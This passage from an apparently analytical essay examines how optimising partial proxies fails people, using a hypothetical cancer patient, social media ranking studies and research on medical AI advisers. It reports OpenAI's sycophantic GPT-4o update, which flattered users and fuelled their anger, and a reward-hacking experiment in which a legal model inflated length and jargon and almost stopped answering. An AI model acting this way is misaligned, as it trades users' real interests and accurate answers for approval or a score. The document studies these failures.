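Neth thinks the procedure assumes the problem is already solved. To use it, someone has to measure every good and know how much each matters at every stage, and people use proxies because they can't do this. The objection is strong for a government or an AI developer but weaker for a doctor with one patient, because the patient can often say what she lacks most at the moment, even if she couldn't put a number on it.

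Neth prefers a less demanding rule, which is to maximise the best proxy available, stop as soon as things seem to be getting worse overall, and then look for a better proxy. This requires only a sense of whether life is improving. But the effects of maximising the proxy may come late, or a decline may have another cause. The rule would also be risky for the shop owner, because some of her losses are permanent. By the time she notices that the intensive treatment is making her life worse, the judge may already have placed the boy with someone else.

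### What if the measure includes every good?

Adding the missing goods doesn't remove the danger if their weights are badly wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies objectives that rise with every good a person cares about but trade them off at the wrong rates. They prove that if the range of possible outcomes is bounded, some objective of this kind leads to the worst of the Pareto-optimal outcomes. In the worked example, that is the life with 10 for health and nothing else.

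The harm, however, depends heavily on the size of the mistake. In this example, if the doctor counts all four goods but gives health twice the weight of each of the others, the best-scoring life has about 7.6 for health and 3.8 for each of the rest. The total is 18.9, only slightly below the best possible. With ten times the weight, health rises to about 9.9, each of the others falls just below 1, and the total drops to 12.8, which is almost as bad as leaving the other goods out.

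Cross and colleagues also prove that an objective can be accurate almost everywhere and still have its highest value at the worst possible outcome. Their example adds a very narrow spike to the true values at that point. They admit that such an objective isn't very natural, and that they have shown only that harmful objectives exist, not that anyone is likely to end up with one. Their theorems are a reason for caution about maximising an imperfect objective, but a patient can't use them to work out how worried she should be about her doctor's objective.

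### Value capture

People also do this to themselves. Someone might buy a step counter to get healthier and a year later be skipping dinner with friends to reach her daily total. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this "value capture". A person with rich, complicated values encounters a simplified, usually numerical version of them and begins to live by that instead. Nguyen set out the idea in a 2024 article, and his book *The Score* is also about scoring systems.

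Nguyen objects that the metric distorts the person's values. Neth agrees that something has gone wrong but asks exactly what, since every proxy simplifies and simple measures are often useful. Neth argues that value capture, like a doctor's narrow objective, is often bad because the person keeps pushing the number up after the harm of doing so has begun to outweigh the benefit. On this account, a step counter is fine for someone who doesn't take it too seriously.

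The mistake may be harder to correct than in the doctor's case. The shop owner can tell her doctor that the survival figure leaves out her grandson. If she too had come to care only about that figure, nobody in the consulting room would point this out.

Desire theorists have some trouble explaining what is wrong here. If a woman has come to want a high step count more than her friends' company, she is getting what she wants. Desire theorists could answer that she wouldn't have this preference if she were fully informed, or if she remembered why she bought the device. An objective list theorist can say more simply that friendship is still good for her and she has less of it.

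People easily make the same mistake with money, because they need it for so many other things. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how small the initial mistake can be. Suppose a man values a pilgrimage at 100 points and needs 40 months to save for each trip. If he goes whenever he can afford to, he averages about 2.5 points a month. Now suppose he also gives himself 5 points for every month in which he has the full amount saved, although the money is worth nothing to him in itself. Once he has saved enough, he can score 5 points a month by never going. He overvalues his savings by only 5 points a month, a twentieth of the value of the pilgrimage, but if he maximises his score he will never go.

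### Better pay and less satisfaction

Most of the evidence that people who try to get the most end up less content comes from psychology. In the 1950s Herbert Simon distinguished maximisers, who look for the best option, from satisficers, who take the first one that is good enough. A maximiser with 400 television channels may spend the evening checking them all and have no time left to watch anything.

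Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz, in *Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (2006), followed students from 11 American colleges and universities through their final year as they looked for jobs. In November 2001, 548 students completed a questionnaire about their tendency to maximise. The researchers contacted them again in February, when 69.5% replied, and in May, when 56% did.

The students who scored above the middle of the scale found jobs paying an average of $44,515, 20% more than the $37,085 average for the others. But they were less satisfied with the jobs they had accepted, averaging 7.02 on a nine-point scale compared with 7.58. They also felt more anxious, tired and pessimistic throughout the search. The link between higher scores and lower satisfaction remained when the researchers accounted for salary, university rank, subject and grades.

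In a passage that the British Psychological Society quotes, Iyengar and colleagues attribute maximisers' lower satisfaction to the number of possibilities they consider, which gives them more to regret and raises their expectations too high. The data give this explanation some support. Students who scored higher on maximising fantasised more about jobs they weren't pursuing and more often wished they had pursued other options, and these tendencies statistically accounted for their lower satisfaction. *Maximizers versus satisficers* suggests that people who try to maximise may concentrate on salary, because it is easy to compare, and neglect other things that make a job satisfying. That would be a case of leaving goods out and would fit the model very well, but Iyengar and colleagues didn't test it.

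The correlation can't show that maximising made anyone less satisfied. Nobody assigned the students to maximise or to satisfice, and people who are hard to please may both search longer and like the result less. The questionnaire makes this explanation more likely, because one of its statements was about having a hard time finding clothes that one really loves, and someone who agrees may be describing dissatisfaction as much as a way of choosing. *Are maximizers really unhappy?*, an article on measuring the tendency to maximise, quotes another item from the full scale, in which people say they treat relationships like clothes and expect to try on a lot of them.

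These statements are about wanting the best of everything, not about maximising one measured good, so a student who looked for the best combination of pay, colleagues and location would also count as a maximiser. The satisfaction results also come from fewer than 150 of the original 548 students, and the last survey took place as they were accepting offers, so it didn't measure how they liked the work. To find out whether neglected goods were the cause, researchers would have to ask job seekers which features they had compared, and survey them again after a year in the job.

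## Do AI systems that pursue a proxy fail people in the same way?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrated their model of an incomplete objective with a website that chooses what to show its users. Social media sites do this, and researchers have compared what their software selects with what users say they want. AI assistants such as ChatGPT raise a similar worry, because their developers train them partly on whether people like the answers.

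### How a proxy gets into the software

According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, about 42 million people use Twitter (now X) each day and write some 400 million new posts, but each person reads only a few hundred. The company wants to keep users entertained so that they see more advertisements. That aim is too vague to determine which post to show next, so the software predicts something more specific, such as whether a user will click on a post, reply to it or watch its video.

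Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop with experts from seven large platforms. They explain that the core of the ranking is typically a weighted sum of predictions about how a user will respond to a post, such as by liking it or replying. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, according to Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*.

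Suppose the shop owner's feed could show her a photo from her grandson's school or an angry post about family courts. She has a 10% chance of liking the photo and a 0.1% chance of replying to it. For the angry post the chances are 2% and 1%. With weights of 1 for a like and 27 for a reply, the scores are

photo: 0.10 + (27 × 0.001) = 0.127

angry post: 0.02 + (27 × 0.01) = 0.29.

The angry post comes first, although she is five times as likely to like the photo.

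AI assistants get their proxy from people's judgements of answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. People care about truth, tone and safety, but the reward model gives each answer a single number, so a sound argument and a convincing fabrication can get the same score.

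Clicks and approval ratings don't measure what later happens to a person's health, savings or family. Those goods influence the software only if they change what somebody clicks on or approves of.

### Do people want what the feed shows them?

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied this question with 806 Twitter users in the United States (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based feed would have shown each person, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

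Overall, users rated tweets in the engagement-based feed slightly higher than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the ratings vary). But they rated the political tweets in the engagement-based feed 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological one. The political tweets the algorithm chose expressed much more anger, and users felt angrier after reading them. Engagement was therefore a tolerable proxy for what users wanted in general, but a bad one for which political tweets they wanted.

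Epstein and colleagues compared the feed with people's values instead. In the autumn of 2024 they recruited 715 American users of X and measured how important 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, were to each of them. A language model then identified the values expressed in posts. Posts from the accounts a user followed mostly fitted that user's values (an average correlation of 0.30), but among those posts, the ones the algorithm promoted tended to express values the user ranked lower (a correlation of −0.15).

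Replies may explain the mismatch. The posts that people liked and reposted fitted their values well, but the posts they replied to did so much less, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. People often reply to something because they object to it. If the ranking counts those replies heavily, it will show them more of what they object to. Epstein and colleagues did not test this explanation experimentally, and their figures on personal engagement come from only 149 people. In a repeat of the study, the mismatch persisted for Democrats but not for Republicans. If the explanation is right, the weights are partly at fault, because likes reflected people's values better than replies did but counted for much less.

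Asking people what they want has its own problems. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by each person's ratings, the resulting feed was less angry and made people happier. It also contained fewer tweets from their political opponents, while the share of tweets attacking those opponents stayed about the same. The researchers could choose from only about twenty tweets per person, so a platform with millions might do better. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young Americans designed feeds for imaginary users. The paper recommends ranking by stated preferences to complement ranking by engagement.

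### Does engagement ranking lower well-being?

Someone can dislike part of her feed without her life going noticeably worse. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023 (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more than those who stayed on the chronological one, and some of their political opinions became more conservative. The researchers found no significant effect on well-being in either direction.

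A larger experiment, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tried to improve the algorithm by using a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the American election of 2024. A control group kept the normal feeds. The others got one of five alternatives, such as one that promoted news from credible sources or one that promoted posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell slightly, by 0.027 standard deviations. Well-being did not detectably change, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

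Changing the ranking led people to use Facebook about 22 seconds less a day and Reddit 12 seconds less, but X 19 seconds more. Another ranking did better than X's own on both usage and social harmony, so X's own ranking was not Pareto-optimal for those two goods. The worse experiences show that a ranking can improve two measured goods at the expense of a third.

Cunningham and colleagues found the same thing in companies' own research. Changes to ranking typically move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. When Facebook changed its ranking to favour "meaningful social interaction", a survey of 100,000 people in 2018 found no difference in general well-being.

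These results are evidence against the idea that engagement ranking seriously harms most users. But the experiments compared one ranking with another among people who kept using the platform, so they can't show how the platform itself affects people. An average can also hide a large effect on a few users. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of diet videos, which may be fine for most viewers but bad for someone with an eating disorder.

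Short-term engagement can even be a poor proxy for long-term engagement. YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos that it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. After three weeks people were watching 0.5% less, but after three months watch time had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some of the ranking terms that favour high-quality posts. Those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. In both cases a broader signal served both the company and its users.

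Other broad signals have helped too. Facebook used small acts, such as closing a post, to model what people dislike, and included the model in its ranking. Survey ratings of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8–10%. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts. But models' predictions of survey answers typically have a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's real answers, so the broader signal is also a rough proxy.

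### The flattering version of ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version gave responses aimed at pleasing people, which included flattering them, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

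OpenAI trains its models on several signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and helpful, and the relative weights of these signals shape the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable answers. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI kept its other aims but gave approval too much influence, so the episode looks more like overweighting one measure than like using a measure that leaves everything else out.

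OpenAI's checks missed the problem. The model did well on the standard tests, none of which measured flattery, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision. Such trials rely on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. The trial therefore mostly measured approval again, which made it a poor check on a training signal that rewarded approval.

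Suppose the shop owner, after a bad week, tells an AI assistant that she will stop treatment and sell the shop tomorrow. She might well give it a thumbs-up that evening if it praises her courage, but not if it asks who would then look after her grandson, even if she was grateful for that question a month later. Her rating can't reflect the consequences of the answer because she gives it before they happen.

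OpenAI published no figures on how many people followed bad advice or what happened to them, so we can't tell from this episode how much harm was done. The episode is still good evidence that what users approve of can differ from what serves them, at least in the developer's own judgement.

### A legal model that stopped answering

Researchers can study such a divergence more closely if they choose the proxy themselves. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. They scored its answers on citations (weight 1), legal jargon (0.7) and length (0.3), which make a text look as if a lawyer wrote it, and gave no credit for being right.

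During training the proxy score rose from about −0.5 to +1.7. The true score, which gave 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, stayed near zero. On 320 new questions, the share that the model answered correctly fell from 50% to 7%, mainly because it had almost stopped answering. It gave a properly formatted answer to 90% of the questions before training and 11% afterwards.

The true score fell only slightly during this collapse, because guessing and not answering both score close to zero. Before training, the model got 50% of the questions right and 40% wrong, for an average score of 0.10. Afterwards it got about 7% right and 4% wrong, for an average of 0.03. The training also destroyed less than the fall in accuracy suggests, because the model's original answers were little better than guesses.

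The cause may be a length limit. Sahoo and Shenk capped each response at 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) and told the model to put its answer last. The proxy kept rewarding length beyond that cap, so the responses grew until they reached it, and the answer may have been cut off. The researchers can't yet tell whether this happened or the model learned to avoid committing to an answer. They trained one model once, with a proxy deliberately unrelated to correctness, so the experiment shows how completely a score can separate from its purpose, but not how often this happens in practice.

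In a 2022 experiment, Leo Gao and colleagues trained language models against a learned reward model, whose score served as a proxy for quality. True quality improved at first, then declined while the proxy score kept rising. The shop owner's health and well-being followed the same pattern in the worked example with four goods.

Adding correctness to the score would not necessarily have solved the problem. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1 on the proxy, while the long responses late in training averaged about 1.0. If correctness had been worth less than about 2 points, the score would still have favoured the long responses over a short correct one.

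### How alike are the software and the specialist?

The shop owner's oncologist and a social media feed are both pushed to improve a partial measure. But the oncologist's measure, survival, is at least part of what the shop owner wants. A doctor who maximises it usually gives the patient more life, even if she loses too much else in the process. Clicks and approval are only evidence of what she likes, not goods in her life, so increasing them may bring her nothing.

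An oncologist also knows that patients have families and savings, and the shop owner can argue about how much they should count. She can't tell a feed that ranks posts by predicted clicks about a court hearing. Most platforms offer controls, such as a button for seeing less of something, but Cunningham and colleagues report that only a few per cent of users use them. Assistants are closer to the human specialist, because the shop owner can tell one about her grandson and its advice can take him into account. Any omission would be in the score that shaped how it responds.

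Software can also push a proxy much further. The oncologist chooses between two treatments, whereas a feed selects from an enormous number of posts every time she opens it.

A patient who doubts her doctor can ask another one. The men whose consultations Delaney and colleagues recorded often got conflicting advice from the urologist and the radiation oncologist, so they at least knew they had a choice to make. By contrast, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time of the flattering update, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that a single default personality can't suit them all. A user could consult another company's assistant, but it might flatter her too if its developers also trained it on approval. A second opinion is a useful check only if it has a different basis from the first. Sahoo and Shenk found this with a score they had designed to detect responses that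 merely looked lawyerly. The score depended mostly on length, which the proxy also rewarded, so after training almost every response scored near the maximum and the score could no longer tell them apart.

An AI system that weighs harms the same way for everyone can give some people the wrong advice, even if its weighting is right on average. Suppose a model estimates a 40% chance that a tumour will spread without an operation. If a missed tumour is three times as bad for one patient as a needless operation, she should have the operation whenever the risk is above 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 25%. If another patient considers the two equally bad, her threshold is 50%. At 40%, the first patient should have the operation and the second should not. A system trained to say "operate" above 25% would recommend it to both. If the system reported the 40% risk instead, each patient could apply her own threshold.

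Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, proves that, under certain conditions, training a model for accurate probabilities and applying preferences afterwards is at least as good as building those preferences into training, whatever they are. Training on a fixed weighting can also make the model discard information that somebody with other priorities would need. Gans makes an exception for people who find probabilities hard to use, who may do better with advice that has the weights built in. A seriously ill patient may well be one of them.

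Developers have one large advantage over a profession because they can change the training signal for everyone at once. OpenAI noticed its mistake within days and took about 24 hours to withdraw the update. The surgeon in Mulley's example never learned that the patient regretted her mastectomy, and American urologists took years to move towards surveillance for low-risk cancers.

But someone has to want the change. A doctor is legally expected to act in the patient's interests, while a social media company earns money from advertisers who pay for users' attention. YouTube and Facebook had a commercial reason to demote low-quality posts, because people who saw fewer of them used the platforms more in the long run. If a feed kept the shop owner coming back during evenings she would otherwise have spent with her grandson, the usage figures would give the company no reason to change the feed.

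## How do AI advisers weigh a person's competing goods?

IBM's Watson for Oncology was the most widely discussed computer adviser in cancer care in the 2010s. It took case details from the patient's medical record, searched the published research, and sorted the possible treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended). It ranked them by disease-free survival, the length of time patients live without the cancer coming back.

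In 2019 the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall objected that no patient had chosen that standard. Watson would probably have ranked the shop owner's intensive treatment first. Her doctor could still have asked about the guardianship, but only as a reason to depart from that ranking. A coloured list also made it easy to forget that anyone had made a value judgement, so medicine risked replacing "doctor knows best" with "computer knows best". McDougall wanted "value-flexible" systems, which would use each patient's values and goals to rank treatments from the start.

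In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, Ezio Di Nucci replied that Watson was not the threat McDougall described. He argued partly that Watson used machine learning and wasn't really AI, but that distinction makes no difference to the shop owner. His better point was that software with enough data could take account of patients' different values, and was better placed to do so than an overworked oncologist. But McDougall had asked for such software, so this is hardly an objection. In *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI*, McDougall (2019) answered that systems like Watson create both risks and opportunities for shared decisions.

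Di Nucci also argued that Watson supplied evidence-based advice, while the doctor and patient still decided together. This defence works for a survival estimate but not for a ranking, because nobody can rank treatments without first deciding what they should be good for. Di Nucci ended with the opposite worry, that adding the patient's values to the calculation could make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. A program could avoid that by showing its medical estimates first and the ranking separately, with the weights that produced it. If the shop owner changed a weight, the ranking might change but the estimates would stay the same. Gans's argument for keeping probabilities separate from preferences supports the same arrangement.

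Debrabander and Mertes, in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggested testing such systems by measuring "value-congruence", or how well a patient's choice fits the patient's own values. Researchers already measure this for patient decision aids, which help people choose between treatments, and could do the same for patients whose doctors use Watson. But they would need a reliable record of each patient's values, and the Italian prostate patients gave different weights depending on how they were asked.

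Three years after IBM began selling Watson, it was falling short of the expectations IBM had created, according to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Patients increasingly take their questions to language models instead. Watson's critics could name the quantity it used to rank treatments, but people have to infer a language model's priorities from what it recommends.

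### Which values do language models put first?

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) built ValuePrism, a test of 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations. In one, a doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against the patient's will. The researchers put each dilemma ten times to each of 12 language models and once to each of 25 American physicians. They studied choices because neither doctors nor models reliably act on the values they profess.

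ValuePrism covers four values: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing individual and public goods fairly). For each value, an option gets +1 if it promotes the value, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither.

Suppose the shop owner has said she would rather not go to the distant hospital. The intensive treatment might then score +1 for beneficence and −1 for autonomy, and the milder one 0 and +1. Subtracting the milder treatment's scores from the intensive one's gives +1 for beneficence and −2 for autonomy. If an adviser gives these values the weights *b* and *a*, ValuePrism takes the log-odds of recommending the intensive treatment to be *b* − 2*a*. With *b* = 1 and *a* = 0.2, the log-odds are 0.6, so the adviser would recommend it about 65% of the time. With *a* = 0.8, they are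 −0.6, or about 35%. The researchers see only the recommendations, so they find the weights that best fit all 50 dilemmas and convert them into shares that add up to 100%.

The models rarely changed their recommendations when given the same dilemma again. Eleven of the 12 gave the same recommendation all ten times on at least half of the dilemmas. The physicians disagreed with each other much more, and in 24 of the 50 dilemmas no more than 70% of them chose the same option. The models were about as consistent on those dilemmas as on the rest.

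This is less damning than it sounds, because each physician answered each dilemma only once. A physician asked the same question ten times might also give the same answer every time. But consistency becomes a problem when one model advises everybody, because patients will mostly hear the same side of a question that divides doctors, whereas a patient who sees two doctors may hear two opinions.

Eight of the 12 models had priorities that a real doctor might have, in that they were no further from the physicians' pooled priorities than 95% of the individual physicians were. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) gave autonomy a share of 6.1% to 12.8%, compared with 43.7% for the physicians as a group.

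These shares depend on how people score the options. When eight physicians rescored the dilemmas, they agreed with each other only 59% of the time, and their scores changed the top value for half of the models. The models' ranking by distance from the physicians changed less. The panel was also small, most of its members came through academic hospitals, and developers have since released newer models.

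A more serious limitation for the shop owner is that the four values are principles of medical ethics, so ValuePrism has no weight for family, money or religion. These goods can enter only indirectly, mostly through autonomy, because every dilemma states what the patient or a representative wants. A patient who refuses treatment for her grandson's sake is exercising her autonomy, so a model that gives autonomy little weight will tend to override the way she balances her own goods. But a model could match the average physician's priorities exactly and still advise her without any information about her family. If Veatch was right about doctors, agreement with them also wouldn't show that a model can identify what is best for her.

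### Does the advice change when patients say what matters?

The shop owner can tell a language model about the boy and the pilgrimage. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested how much such statements change the advice of four models: GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The models recommended treatment for two patients, one on chemotherapy and one with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder, and rated how aggressive each treatment was from 1 to 5. Each case came in 13 versions. One gave no preferences. In each of the others, the patient took a side on one of six questions, such as whether quality of life matters more than length of life, or how much cost matters.

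All four models reported every time that they had acknowledged the patient's values. But adding the patient's preferences changed their ratings by an average of only 0.5 points (Gemini) to 1.1 points (DeepSeek). When the preferences clearly called for more or less aggressive treatment, DeepSeek's ratings always moved in the right direction, while Gemini's did so 62.5% of the time.

The models' starting points differed by more than that. When the patient stated no preferences, GPT-5.2's ratings averaged 3.5, while Claude's and Gemini's averaged 2.0. A patient's choice of model could therefore affect the advice more than the preferences she states.

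Basu's very small study ran each version of the two cases only once on each model, for 104 runs in all. The models rated their own recommendations, and no clinician checked whether a one-point change meant a real difference in treatment.

It is also unclear how far the ratings should have moved. The averages include preferences with no clear bearing on aggressiveness, such as how much say patients want in their own care, and those moved the ratings least. Statements about risk moved them by about 1.2 points. A model that starts at 2 can also fall by only one point, however strongly the patient wants gentler treatment. The study is therefore weak evidence that models give patients' priorities too little weight. It is better evidence that patients shouldn't be reassured by a model's statement that it has considered their values, since the models' answers included this statement whether or not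 the advice changed.

Chandak and colleagues found that the models' written explanations usually discussed values on both sides of a dilemma but nearly always favoured the same side. But when the researchers reversed the value-laden content of the cases, three models changed their recommendations 23% of the time on average, compared with less than 9% when the content was only reworded.

Basu also tried six ways of making GPT-5.2 respond more to what patients said. Telling it to list the patient's values before reasoning did not help. Telling it to score each treatment on several criteria, much as in multi-attribute utility theory, raised the number of moves in the right direction from four out of eight to five, a difference that could easily be chance.

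A patient can roughly check whether an AI adviser takes her priorities into account by asking the same question again with the opposite priorities. If the recommendation doesn't change, either the medical case is overwhelming or the adviser isn't taking her priorities into account.

### Could a machine recognise a hard choice?

If neither treatment is better for the shop owner, even a model that fully accounted for her priorities could not recommend a best option. In *Human in the Loop!*, Ruth Chang wants machines to recognise such cases. She expects software to make more and more choices for people, and thinks it should face hard choices if people do. In her view, a machine may toss a coin when it is merely uncertain or when nobody can compare the options. When two options are on a par, how they compare does not make a coin toss permissible, so the machine should stop and wait for a person.

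According to *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, Chang is leading a team developing such software. In recruitment, the software would flag a hard choice between two candidates. The hiring committee would then decide which values matter most, and its answer would also shape later rankings. The team is also working on an app for personal choices. It would take the shop owner through the values at stake and ask what she was prepared to commit to. If she committed to bringing up her grandson, that could settle the treatment decision now and might also bear on whether she should sell the shop. The one-year project used simplified "toy" models, so nobody yet knows whether people choose better with such help.

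Current language models rarely leave a choice to the person unless prompted to. When Chandak and colleagues removed the instruction to choose one of the two recommendations, about 99% of responses still recommended one. This is partly because the researchers wrote the dilemmas to make delay difficult.

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), the philosopher Kangyu Wang explains why it is difficult to build a machine that recognises these hard choices. Many AI agents choose by a weighted sum, which always ranks one option above the other or scores them as equal. Others list the Pareto-optimal options, but that list can contain several options even when the choice is easy. For example, the shop owner might have to choose between one extra day of life and keeping the guardianship. Both options would be on the list, since each is better in one respect, yet she would choose easily. An even split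 in a model's probabilities doesn't identify a hard choice either, because the model may only be uncertain, or the options may be equally good.

Wang suggests giving the machine several sets of weights, each a reasonable way to balance the goods, and letting it prefer an option only when all the sets agree. In the earlier model, the intensive treatment scores 5, and the milder one scores 4 plus whatever the guardianship and the pilgrimage are worth in years of life. Suppose that worth is 0.6, 0.9 or 1.4 years under three sets of weights, so the milder treatment scores 4.6, 4.9 or 5.4. A majority vote would favour the intensive treatment by two to one, but under Wang's rule the machine would report a hard choice. It would still do so if the intensive treatment added one more day of survival, but with another full year that treatment would win under all three sets.

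Wang offers this as a concept and has not tested it. The results would depend heavily on where the weights came from. If an engineer used 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 because most patients' priorities fall in that range, all three sets would favour the intensive treatment, and the machine would classify the shop owner's hard choice as easy. It could make the same mistake if nobody had included the pilgrimage in its data. The method deals with goods that can't be fully ranked, but it can't correct weights that are wrong for this person or supply goods the measure leaves out. A disagreement between the sets may also mean only that the machine lacks information about her priorities, in which case it should get that information from her before it classifies the choice as hard.

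Wang doubts that machines should always stop and let a person decide. A self-driving car constantly trades safety against speed and comfort, and it would be useless, and possibly dangerous, if it kept handing those choices to the driver. The shop owner has until the end of the month to decide, so this objection doesn't apply to her. Wang also disagrees with Chang about settling hard choices by tossing a coin. Choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona can be hard, but Wang sees nothing wrong with picking one at random.

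Wang acknowledges that language models complicate the argument, because they can call a choice hard and explain why without choosing anything themselves. Wang regards this as predicting what people would write, and doubts that developers could make it reliable. Records of what people chose don't show why they chose it. A man who went to Lisbon may have preferred it all along, picked it at random, or come to prefer it while thinking it over. These are good reasons not to trust a model blindly when it calls a choice hard. But a model can give good advice without experiencing the choice as hard. It would serve the shop owner well if it described both treatments accurately and told her, correctly, that the facts don't make either one better.

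Even an AI that recognised a hard choice couldn't resolve it as the patient can. In Wang's account, people resolve hard choices by reconsidering their aims until they prefer one option, and no known AI can change its own objectives in that way. Wang isn't sure anyone should build one that could, since its new aims might conflict with those of the people it serves. This limitation matters less for an adviser, because the aims that need reconsidering are the patient's.

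In a summary of the 2025 article *Apples and oranges*, Allan McCay also calls for models that can detect when values can't be measured on a single scale, and suggests a kind of Turing test for this ability. (A machine passes Alan Turing's original test if people can't tell its answers from a human's.) McCay thinks the difficulty of handling such values could slow the automation of legal work, which often involves trade-offs such as justice against efficiency. But people can often rank goods that have no common scale, so a good test would have to include easy choices between very different goods and fail any model that classed them as hard.

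### Codes that list several values

Instead, AI developers have mostly written down several values and trained models to respect them all. Chandak and colleagues note, for example, that Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude tells it to weigh people's autonomy, protection from harm, individual wellbeing and fair treatment. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for how models behave.

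Codes like these can mention goods that a survival figure leaves out. But like the objective lists that Hawkins complained about, they name several values without settling how much of one is worth giving up for another. If the shop owner asks for help turning down the intensive treatment, respect for her autonomy favours helping her, while protecting her from harm may mean arguing with her, and a model can follow the code by doing either.

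Wang argues that training on a constitution doesn't remove the trade-off between values, because developers still make it when they combine their aims into a single score during training. That balance then shapes the trained model's answers. Wang is right about the score, but it ranks answers rather than treatments. If the highest score goes to an answer that sets out both treatments and asks the shop owner about her family, a model can maximise its score without ranking the treatments.

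A more general objection is that any system that acts makes some trade-off, whatever its designers intended. An assistant that leaves the choice to the person must still present some facts before others, and its design must determine how close two options have to be before it calls the choice hard. Waiting for the shop owner's answer isn't neutral either if the tumour is growing. The objection is correct, but it applies much more strongly to a system that acts on its own ranking than to one that gives advice. An adviser that mentions survival first has influenced her, but she can still ask about the hearing.

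Designers can also leave the main trade-off to people who know they are making it. Wang describes a study of liver transplants in the United States, in which researchers simulated hundreds of rules for allocating organs and compared them by total deaths, differences in access between regions and the distance organs travelled. They could then discard every rule that wasn't Pareto-optimal and leave policymakers to choose among the rest. The chosen rule then ranks waiting patients automatically each time a liver arrives.

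### Disagreement between people

The shop owner's conflict is between goods in her own life, whereas a liver policy has to settle conflicts between patients. Most research on "pluralistic alignment", which aims to make AI reflect more than one set of values, is also about differences between people. Chandak and colleagues describe three versions, which Sorensen and others distinguished in 2024. An Overton pluralist model presents the full range of reasonable answers, a steerable model adapts to whichever perspective the user asks for, and a distributional model gives each answer as often as people in some population would.

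Disagreement and inner conflict can occur separately. Two patients may disagree about how to weigh survival against family, although each finds her own choice easy. Wang points out that a group of experts could also agree completely about which values matter, yet all find the same choice hard because they accept several ways of weighing those values.

Pooling people's priorities can hide the differences between them. Suppose that half of the patients in the shop owner's position think the guardianship and the pilgrimage are worth 0.2 years of life, and the other half think they are worth 1.8. The intensive treatment scores 5, and the milder one scores 4.2 for the first group and 5.8 for the second, so the intensive treatment is better for the first group and the milder one is better for the second. But the average value is one year, which gives the milder treatment a score of 5, so a model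 that used the average would treat the options as equally good for everyone. A distributional model would recommend each treatment half the time, and if it didn't know which group a patient belonged to, half of its recommendations would be wrong.

A steerable model could advise both groups correctly if they told it their priorities. Chandak and colleagues cite evidence that current models are hard to steer, and Basu's results suggest that some models respond to patients much more than others do. Steering also requires the patient to have settled priorities. If the shop owner is torn, she may get more from an Overton answer, which would give the case for each treatment.

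Chandak and colleagues also raise the possibility of consulting several models with different priorities, as a kind of jury. If the models disagreed, she would learn that reasonable advisers can differ about a case like hers. But the choice might still be easy for her, because she might already know exactly what she wanted.

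## Who should decide when a person's goods conflict, and how?

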